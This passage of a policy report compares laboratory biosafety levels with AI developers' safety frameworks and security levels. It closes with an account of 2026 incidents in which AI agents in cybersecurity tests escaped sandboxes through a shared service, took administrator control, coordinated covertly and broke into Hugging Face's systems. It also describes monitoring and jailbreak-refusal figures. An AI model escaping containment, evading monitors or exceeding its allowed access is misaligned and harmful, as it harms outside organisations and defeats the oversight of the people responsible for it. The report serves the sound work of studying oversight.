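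According to the Brazilian article, CSET found BSL-3 laboratories in 57 countries. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases*, which models the danger of laboratory leaks, instead gives 57 as CSET's count of laboratories worldwide, and remarks that this is suspiciously close to another dataset's total. The paper seems to have mistaken the number of countries for the number of laboratories. The Brazilian article says eight countries had more than ten institutions each, so the total must be at least 88.

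### What drove the growth

Before 1990 the United States had two BSL-4 laboratories, at Fort Detrick and at the CDC in Atlanta. *Oversight Without Obstruction*, a 2008 article, cites GAO's finding that institutions built three more in the 1990s. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, the government saw pathogens as a terrorist threat as well as a natural one, and by 2007 ten more laboratories were finished, under construction or planned.

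In 2003, SARS gave Asian governments their own reason to build containment laboratories, because a new virus had spread between countries before scientists understood it. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) attributes further growth to diseases including MERS, Ebola, Zika and mpox. The West African Ebola epidemic also brought foreign donors. In 2015, China helped Sierra Leone build its first fixed BSL-3 laboratory; the country previously had only mobile ones.

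After COVID-19 began, nine countries announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories, and five of those countries would be getting their first. India, which had two, announced four more. Live Science's *Countries hosting dangerous pathogen labs lack biosecurity* gives regional totals for 2021. By 2023, Asia's total had risen from 13 to 20, Europe and North America had each gained one laboratory, and South America had planned its first. Asia accounted for seven of the ten additions, but 11 of its 20 laboratories were not yet working.

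It is less clear how fast the number of working laboratories has grown. A count from 2010 and 2011 found 38 worldwide, so a rise to 51 would be an increase of about a third in 12 years, but Medical Brief reports that the number roughly doubled in a decade. The earlier total may have included unfinished sites, or later researchers may have found laboratories that the earlier count missed.

Governments mostly say they build these laboratories for public health, and the ownership figures support this. Of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories whose owners Global BioLabs could identify, 41 were government public health laboratories, 13 mainly served defence, 10 belonged to universities and 2 were private. But public health and defence research overlap. Koblentz told George Mason University (2021) that most Ebola research before 2014 was for biodefence, and that health workers then used its results against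 the West African epidemic.

### Building costs and upkeep

According to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*, the BSL-4 laboratory in Wuhan cost 300 million yuan (about US$44 million) to build, and the high-containment animal disease laboratory at Geelong in Australia cost A$185 million. The projects were decades apart and very different in size, so these figures are at best a rough guide to the cost of a new laboratory.

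Maintaining a maximum-containment laboratory can be harder than building one. The fans, alarms and breathing-air system need upkeep even when no experiments are funded. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* considered whether the continent needed new facilities, when at least four were already being planned or built, and concluded that the most urgent issue was how to sustain the existing ones. The eight in the European Union had about 1,800 square metres of containment space in total, or roughly 225 each, so even fairly small laboratories were difficult to fund.

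Poorer countries have further difficulties. The Science for Africa Foundation's *Africa needs more pathogen research labs* lists gaps in staff, funding, spare parts and scheduled audits.

Even the existence of a donated laboratory can be uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues write that Kyrgyzstan established a BSL-4 laboratory with Canadian support, but Kyrgyzstan is not among the 27 countries on the Global BioLabs list. A table of laboratories in the National Academies' *Developing Norms for the Provision of Biological Laboratories in Low-Resource Contexts* (2019) gives Armenia's level as "BSL-2?".

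### The BSL-3+ label

Global BioLabs also found 57 laboratories that called themselves BSL-3+ or "BSL-3 enhanced", 55 of them operating. These are BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions, and they most often study highly pathogenic bird flu. Some have handled the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus or done experiments that make a pathogen more virulent or easier to transmit.

There is no international guidance on which extra precautions a laboratory needs to be called BSL-3+, and the few national guidance documents differ. One laboratory might filter its exhaust air and treat its wastewater, while another might only give staff more training and restrict access. King's College London found little or no research showing that these enhancements provide enough extra safety for the work.

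Experts disagree on what the BSL-3+ label is for. Global BioLabs describes it as suitable for work whose risks do not necessarily warrant BSL-4. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, lists BSL-3+ alongside BSL-4 in a chart of laboratories for Risk Group 4 agents such as Ebola virus. A reader of that chart could easily conclude that a BSL-3 laboratory with a few additions is adequate for Ebola research.

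The total is also unreliable because the list omits any laboratory that takes the same precautions without using the label. Some of the research that could do the most harm if it went wrong therefore takes place in laboratories that assign themselves to this category. King's College London recommends that WHO write criteria for the category.

### What the scorecards measure

Global BioLabs also scored the laws of the 27 countries that had or planned a BSL-4 laboratory. It used 41 metrics: 18 for biosafety, 18 for biosecurity and five for dual-use research. Some metrics are worth more than one point, so the maximum score is 48. For example, a country earns points for a national list of dangerous pathogens, a body that enforces the rules, mandatory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.

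Total scores ranged from 46 for Canada to 3 for Saudi Arabia. Twenty-one countries scored in the high band for biosafety, 12 for biosecurity and only one, Canada, for dual-use research. Nine countries, including China, Russia and Singapore, scored zero on dual-use research. The project found no national or funder oversight of this research in 22 of the 27 countries.

George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) reported that three of 26 countries had national dual-use policies, while the 2023 report found comprehensive legislation in one of 27. The number probably fell because the 2023 report counted laws instead of policies, not because two countries abandoned their oversight.

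As a check on the scores, the last column below shows how many of the ten components in GAO's comparison each country's national documents matched.

| Country | Biosafety (20) | Biosecurity (18) | Dual-use (10) | Total (48) | Comparable in GAO's study (10) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 | 10 |
| Australia | 20 | 17 | 3 | 40 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 | 7 |
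| Japan | 19 | 17 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 | 7 |
| South Africa | 16 | 4 | 1 | 21 | 4 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 7 |

Japan ranks near the top of the Global BioLabs study and at the bottom of GAO's, while India does well in GAO's and badly in the Global BioLabs study. A government could therefore cite whichever result it preferred. Neither country changed its laws enough in the three years between the studies to explain the differences. Global BioLabs may have counted the Japanese rules on particular organisms that GAO set aside. GAO also accepted guidelines, whereas Global BioLabs gave points only for public measures with statutory force, so a country with thorough but voluntary guidance would do better in GAO's study.

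Both studies examined documents. King's College London warns that its scores do not show how rigorously a country applies its laws or whether laboratories obey them, and that they leave out good practice that goes beyond the law. The scores also show little about how much work a law covers. The United States, for example, scores 19 out of 20 for biosafety, but a private company there can grow tuberculosis bacteria without federal approval of its laboratory.

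*Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* surveyed laboratories in 18 European countries in 2016 and 2017. BSL-3 laboratories in the same country differed considerably in how they managed risk, perhaps as much as laboratories in different countries did, so a national score would be a poor guide to any one BSL-3 laboratory. The BSL-4 laboratories seemed more alike, but the sample was too small to be confident.

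### Do more laboratories mean more risk?

"The more labs and people working with dangerous pathogens, the higher the risks", Lentzos told reporters when the 2023 report came out. If every laboratory has the same small probability *p* of a serious escape in a year, and escapes are independent, the probability of at least one among *n* laboratories is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose, for illustration, that each laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance of an escape each year. The chance of at least one escape in a year is then about 10 per cent with 51 laboratories and about 13 per cent with 69. If the 18 new laboratories are five times as likely as the old ones to have an escape, because their staff are inexperienced and their governments rarely inspect them, the yearly chance rises to about 25 per cent, so in this example the quality of the new laboratories matters much more than their number.

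Inexperience at new laboratories is a reasonable concern. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers*, written during the US expansion, credits most of the older laboratories with an exceptional safety record. They had a small, close-knit workforce, and directors trained new staff themselves. A country opening its first BSL-4 laboratory has no such workforce, and several countries recruiting at once will compete for the same few experts.

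An escaped pathogen could also do more harm in a city. Of the 62 BSL-4 sites with known locations, 46 have more than 50,000 people living within two and a half miles. But a remote laboratory would find it harder to recruit staff and get urgent repairs, and infected workers could still travel to cities.

*Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* tries to estimate the risk country by country. It adds up the floor area *a* of a country's BSL-3+ and BSL-4 laboratories and multiplies the sum by a factor *b* based on the country's Global BioLabs score:

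*r* = *b* × (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *aₙ*)

If *b* were the raw score, better laws would raise the estimated risk, so the score is presumably inverted in the equation. Global BioLabs also had floor areas for only 46 of its 69 BSL-4 laboratories, and the model uses an average for any laboratory of unknown size, including BSL-3+ laboratories. Floor area is also a weak measure of danger, since a small room where researchers grow large amounts of virus may be riskier than a large one that mostly stores samples.

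The best argument for building more laboratories is that dangerous pathogens turn up in places that don't have any. During an outbreak, doctors need to know within a day or so what their patients have, and sending samples to another continent takes longer and adds risks. Without a suitable local laboratory, somebody may open the samples on an ordinary bench. According to *Feasibility of establishing a biosafety level 3 tuberculosis culture laboratory*, an article on a Ugandan laboratory, demand for BSL-3 facilities will probably grow even though most low-income countries will struggle to afford them.

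This argument supports diagnostic laboratories much more strongly than it supports research at maximum containment. Testing for a virus usually requires far less containment than growing it, as with COVID-19. A country that regularly has outbreaks of Lassa fever may need reliable tests, safety cabinets and a well-run BSL-3 laboratory before it needs a BSL-4 laboratory. Diagnosing patients also doesn't require making pathogens more transmissible.

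Zoppè's *High-level biocontainment laboratories* (2025) argues for less of the most dangerous research and more openness about the rest. The two peer reviewers of its second version disagreed about whether to approve it. Like Zoppè's article, the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* warns that research meant to prevent pandemics could cause one, but it puts more emphasis on strengthening oversight.

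### Oversight without a registry

A partial registry of BSL-4 laboratories already exists. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, countries are supposed to declare their maximum-containment laboratories every year in reports called confidence-building measures. According to King's College London, 25 of the 27 countries on the Global BioLabs list submit these reports, but only nine make them public. If the other 16 published theirs, outsiders could check the list against official declarations at almost no cost. Countries are not required to declare BSL-3+ laboratories.

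No similar source exists for BSL-3 laboratories. Peters (2018) tried to build a working database of high-containment laboratories worldwide and called the result "certainly far from complete". Without a complete count, accident figures are hard to interpret. The 309 laboratory incidents recorded between 2000 and 2021 might represent a very low rate or a worrying one, depending on how many laboratories were operating and how many reported accidents.

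Without a registry, outsiders may not notice when a laboratory loses its donor funding and stops replacing its filters. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements. A registry would show donors and neighbouring governments where to offer help first, though it would not create the missing rules.

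In India, oversight of BSL-3 laboratories came after construction. *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity*, published in February 2026, describes how separate government departments built the laboratories for their own needs, with uneven staffing. The government has since brought 22 of them into a national network, and two leading institutes have trained their staff to test human, animal and environmental samples. This is a sensible fix, but closing a bad laboratory would mean losing diagnostic capacity that people have come to rely on.

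King's College London points out that countries with planned laboratories still have time to strengthen their laws. A government can most easily require registration, proof of long-term funding and an outside inspector before construction starts, when it can refuse permission without shutting anything down. A government that allowed only a few AI containment facilities could also set these requirements before construction and have a complete list of licensed sites from the first day, though it would still have to look for unlicensed ones.

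## The safety and security levels already written for AI

A government that licensed AI facilities could build its requirements on existing schemes. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have each published a graded scheme for their own models. The research organisation RAND has also graded ways of protecting a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so weights are an AI developer's closest equivalent to a laboratory's virus samples.

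### Anthropic's levels in 2023

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely after" the US biosafety levels, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy covered only catastrophes that would not have happened without an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
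| ASL-1 | No plausible risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to add much risk; Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests; tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomous replication | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; intensive attempts by experts to misuse the model before release |
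| ASL-4 and above | No definition yet | Anthropic promised definitions before it trained an ASL-3 model |

A model would reach ASL-3 if it met the threshold for either misuse or autonomy. For misuse, Anthropic compared the help a model could give an attacker with what the attacker could get from search engines and textbooks. For autonomy, it drew up tasks that a system would need to do to gather resources and survive without human help, and set the threshold at an overall success rate of 50 per cent. A model also counted if it could reach either threshold after improvements costing less than 1 per cent of the cost of its training, presumably because a thief could afford them.

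Anthropic took the idea of cumulative safeguards from biosafety. It also meant an ASL number to refer to a set of safeguards, as a BSL number does, but accepted "an ASL-3 model" as shorthand. An ASL could go down as well as up, for example if defences against biological attacks improved.

Anthropic acknowledged that the main difference is that BSL-4 covers pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it".

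The policy used "containment" more broadly than biologists do, to cover both the risk of someone stealing the weights and the risk of a model escaping during internal use. But the ASL-3 containment measures mostly addressed theft, so they resembled a laboratory's rules for securing stored samples more than its rules for preventing pathogens from escaping.

The policy's strongest promise was to pause training or delay release whenever Anthropic could not put the next level's safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written for the British government in the same period, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

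### How Anthropic loosened the scheme

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) logs its changes since 2023. "ASL" had described both models and safeguards until October 2024, when version 2.0 limited it to safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds for models. Safeguards could also vary with how a model was used. A general release needed intensive testing by people trying to defeat the safeguards, while internal research could rely on access controls and monitoring. This brought the policy closer to biosafety practice, in which containment depends on the procedure as well as the agent.

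Version 2.0 also stopped treating the ability to replicate autonomously as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, though this was the trigger most relevant to containing autonomous AI. A model that passed the replication tests would instead get further tests, and Anthropic would prepare stronger safeguards faster. Anthropic explained that it had set the original trigger while still working out what the threat was, and had concluded that replication ability at that level did not justify ASL-3.

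In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define each level before reaching the one below, because dangerous capabilities did not arrive in neat groups. In May it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first relevant models and excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It made this exclusion because it was mainly worried about large numbers of people misusing a model to make weapons, and a widely shared trick for defeating the safeguards seemed a likelier cause of that than theft by an employee. US law takes the opposite approach to pathogens, requiring FBI checks on everyone with access to select agents.

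Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, developers have released more powerful models.
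- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, and it had not.
- **Unaffordable safeguards.** One company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone.

The first problem hardly arises in biology. Ebola virus, for example, changes little over a three-year study.

ASLs now describe only the safeguards Anthropic maintains for existing models. For future models, the company considered a list of controls "overly rigid", so its policy instead sets out what a developer should be able to argue, for example that its AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. WHO also moved away from fixed levels in 2020, but it kept core requirements for every laboratory, and national regulators can still reject a laboratory's reasoning. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer,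 an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough.

### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic now commits itself to delaying development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

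Anthropic says that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a reasonable argument for a company with rivals, but it conflicts with what Anthropic wrote in 2023. At that time, it refused to count other companies' models when it measured the risk of its own, because a dangerous model elsewhere did not make a dangerous Claude acceptable. The current policy lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems are already dangerous. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve. A laboratory inspector would not accept a broken exhaust fan because another laboratory had no fan.

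In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited the company for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking its promises later.

Anthropic can still pause when it wants to. In November 2026 it postponed early training of its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused general releases of new advanced models, which Mathur does not mention. Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy or known what had to happen before training could start.

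### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades models separately in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is close to Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophe.

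OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires robust safeguards before the release of any model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, so the framework treats merely having such a model as a hazard.

OpenAI's 2025 framework classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, which it had not yet written.

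An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### What changed for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used the Critical threshold in practice in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser, escaped its protective sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer.

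OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new controls on research. Programs written by a model now run in stronger isolation, and a single compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet. The strictest controls cover all work with Astra and cyber-related work with any other model. The rule for cyber-related work is closer to biosafety than anything in the framework, because it depends on what the researchers are doing.

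Detectors also inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff who cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. Even if everyone meets these targets, an hour could pass before anyone stops the work, and a fast AI system could do a great deal in that time. In a BSL-4 laboratory, by contrast, an interlock has to respond to a failed exhaust fan almost immediately. For the released version of Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity automatically. It estimates that monitoring in research adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

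OpenAI reported two encouraging test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent matters because attackers can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

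1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection behind the refusals, but the sum shows why it needs them.

The other test gave models very difficult or impossible tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests, and even a hundred tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of about 3 per cent. A model might also behave differently if it recognised the test.

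The new level affected users too. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The Critical threshold therefore had expensive consequences, but OpenAI did not fully halt development. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted its largest planned training run of this kind on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. It then decided that its own new safeguards were sufficient. Because OpenAI only suspected in August that Astra was Critical, it could argue that its promise to halt did not yet apply. An outside regulator would probably have wanted to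 settle that question before the training resumed.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company began releasing Astra on 3 September. The greatest practical difference from biosafety is probably that a model at OpenAI's highest level can go to the public once the company has restricted its most dangerous uses, whereas a biological agent that needs BSL-4 stays inside a BSL-4 laboratory.

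Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI had also decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. It sets teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the research systems, which tests containment roughly as switching off a fan does in a BSL-4 laboratory.

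Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's scheme sets a fixed level for a system whose only known danger is that it can copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists that ability as a subject for research, and Anthropic removed it as an automatic trigger in 2024. A regulator of autonomous AI would have to define that level itself.

### RAND's levels, defined by the attacker

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights grades protection by the strongest attacker that it should withstand:

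1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as national intelligence services
5. top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

This approach has the advantage that the goal stays the same when technology changes. A lock that stopped criminals in 2024 may fail in 2027, and the developer then has to replace it to stay at level three. Hired attackers of the right strength can also test, up to a point, whether a developer meets a level. This becomes very difficult at level five, since few organisations can imitate a major intelligence service that has made the target its top priority.

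RAND judged level five "currently not possible", a phrase Anthropic quoted when it rewrote its policy, and thought that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Work toward that level remains incomplete. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had launched "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. In November, Mathur reported that the company had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Both steps should make theft harder, but the number of issues fixed doesn't show how many remain or whether an intelligence service could find one.

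Anthropic's current policy recommends stronger security for the industry than the company promises to provide alone. It recommends roughly RAND's level four for any developer whose models could replace the rare specialists needed to create new biological or chemical weapons. For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which began as a standard against non-state attackers.

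RAND's levels also leave out much of what a containment facility must do, because they deal with people who want to steal the weights. The facility would have to stop the system inside from getting out as well. Many measures, such as isolated networks and strict limits on who can copy files, help with both. But a system like Astra, running inside the facility with permission to execute programs, starts with access that an outside attacker would have to work hard to gain.

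### Comparison with biosafety levels

| | What it grades | Who assigns the level | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | A procedure with an agent in a particular laboratory | The institution, after a risk assessment; sometimes a regulator | Internal committees; government inspectors where the law provides for them | Correction, an order to stop work, or loss of registration |
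| Anthropic's ASLs | Safeguards, matched to a model's capabilities | Anthropic | Its staff, board and oversight trust; a yearly outside review of procedure | A pause under the 2023 policy; now mostly at Anthropic's discretion |
| OpenAI's thresholds | A model's capabilities in one area | OpenAI's leadership, on internal advice | A committee of the board | No release, or a halt to development, until OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient |
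| RAND's levels | Protection of the weights against a given attacker | Whoever adopts them | Nobody, unless a company or regulator arranges it | Nothing, unless another rule applies |

The AI developers assign their own levels, as most US laboratories do, but the outside checks on those decisions differ. If a university assigns Ebola research to BSL-2, federal inspectors can stop the work. The yearly outside review of Anthropic covers whether the company followed its main procedures, and the policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from that review. The oversight trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but the policy requires one only when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

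Self-checking finds some faults. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy during the first year, including a set of tests that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. That may be right, but Anthropic was assessing its own breaches of a policy it had written.

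The law has begun to add some pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, notes that company policies of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. That is less than a millionth of Anthropic's stock market value, which was about $1.3 trillion in late November. Losing permission to run the model would be a much more serious penalty.

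### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the policies of 12 AI companies on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

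Stelling and colleagues define containment measures as information security controls that stop people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. They count these as risk treatment, along with safeguards on use and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21 per cent, and the best practices combined would have scored 54 per cent. Measures against loss of control were especially weak, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

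Companies lost marks for vague or postponed commitments. Many promised to develop a safeguard later, or said they "may consider" a pause. Stelling and colleagues want companies to specify safeguards in advance, because otherwise outsiders cannot judge whether the planned response is adequate until the danger has arrived.

That objection also bears on requirements that state only an outcome, such as Anthropic's goal that non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights. In 2024 Anthropic moved its ASL-3 requirements further toward stating outcomes so that it could adapt its methods as it learned more. This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed list of software controls can become outdated within months. But the US verification policy for BSL-4 laboratories includes both a required outcome and a list of failures that engineers must simulate. An AI developer could likewise commit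 itself to a test of its stated outcome, which would otherwise be little more than an aspiration.

The study scored what companies had written rather than what they did, and looked at whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. The individual scores are also out of date, because the study came out before Anthropic's rewrite and before Astra. The finding about independent oversight is less dated. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who are a much weaker check than government inspectors because they are company employees.

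### Levels without a regulator

Some virologists resent that AI companies borrowed the language of biosafety without the regulation. Rasmussen's *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026) retells the year's AI incidents as though they had happened in virus laboratories. In the satire, "Lab 1" keeps leaking new viruses into other institutions while announcing how dangerous its next one will be, and a member of the public keeps asking when somebody will step in. Rasmussen, a virologist, points out that institutions, local authorities and national governments regulate her field. She does not discuss ASLs, but her complaint applies to them. If a company broke its own BSL-4 rules three times in a summer, regulators would not let it decide for itself when to reopen.

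Some privately funded high-containment work in the United States needs no federal licence, so Rasmussen overstates how tightly virology is regulated when she says that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks. Her comparison works best for work with select agents, where the government can withdraw permission.

The developers have done little to defend self-regulation. Anthropic writes in its current policy that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and calls for legislation. He does not address the virologists, but he accepts much of their argument. Under his proposal, as Mathur describes it, government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block internal training as well as commercial release.

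Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that it would be infeasible, that the benefits of AI are too great, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also defends companies' voluntary measures, because good practice at one developer can put pressure on the others. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, which is some evidence for this. But Anthropic now says it cannot keep to its highest standards unless its competitors do too, and that is a strong reason to make the standards compulsory. A regulator that could block internal training would come closer to the select agent rules than any level the companies have written for themselves.

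## Failures of isolation in AI tests in 2026

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked, or tried to attack, computers belonging to real organisations. (An agent is an AI model with tools that let it work through many steps by itself.) The attacks came from OpenAI's research systems, test environments built by the contractor Irregular, and the research systems of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran these tests without the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, because they wanted to measure its full ability. Without the filters, people outside depended much more on the test site's isolation for protection.

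OpenAI's agents got past the barriers the company had built. Irregular's tests were connected to the internet by mistake, while AISI had connected its agents on purpose.

| Tests | Internet access intended | Actual access | Who noticed | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own, July | No direct access | Agents got past the controls | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July |
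| Anthropic's models at Irregular, January and from April | None | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in July and August | 30 July for three incidents; later for the fourth |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular, date not given | None | Open by mistake | Irregular, by 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's model at Irregular, date not given | None | Open by mistake | Not given | Early August |
| AISI's own, 25–28 July | Open | Open | AISI, 28 July | 4 August |

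### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July test measured how well agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access, but agents could fetch software packages from an internal service that many runs shared. On 8 July, agents began using that service to reach the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for material to help with the test.

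*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used it, each in a separate sandbox.

OpenAI had received several warnings. By 26 May, agents doing other work had reached the internet through the shared service, and an internal team saw some of this activity at about that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

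OpenAI took the service offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. A BSL-4 laboratory is expected to test its containment again after repairing a major fault. OpenAI could have done the equivalent by having a closely supervised team, or another AI model, attack the repaired barrier before restarting the tests.

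Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's systems started an investigation, and on 20 July the two companies found that their records contained the same stolen credentials. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the following day, but this was ten days after the break-in had begun and 56 days after agents had used the shared service to reach the internet in May.

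OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the research model that had done most of the damage. It then introduced stronger isolation, with riskier programs running on virtual machines and separate network controls around the sandbox and around the wider cluster of computers. OpenAI is also building a tool to halt tests across the company.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff had already received an alert in June and let the test continue, so OpenAI's plan to specify which warnings require escalation and who can stop the work may be at least as useful as the new monitoring.

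### One contractor and three developers

Irregular builds simulated company networks in which AI developers test their models. A model typically has to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, although a configuration error had left the connection open.

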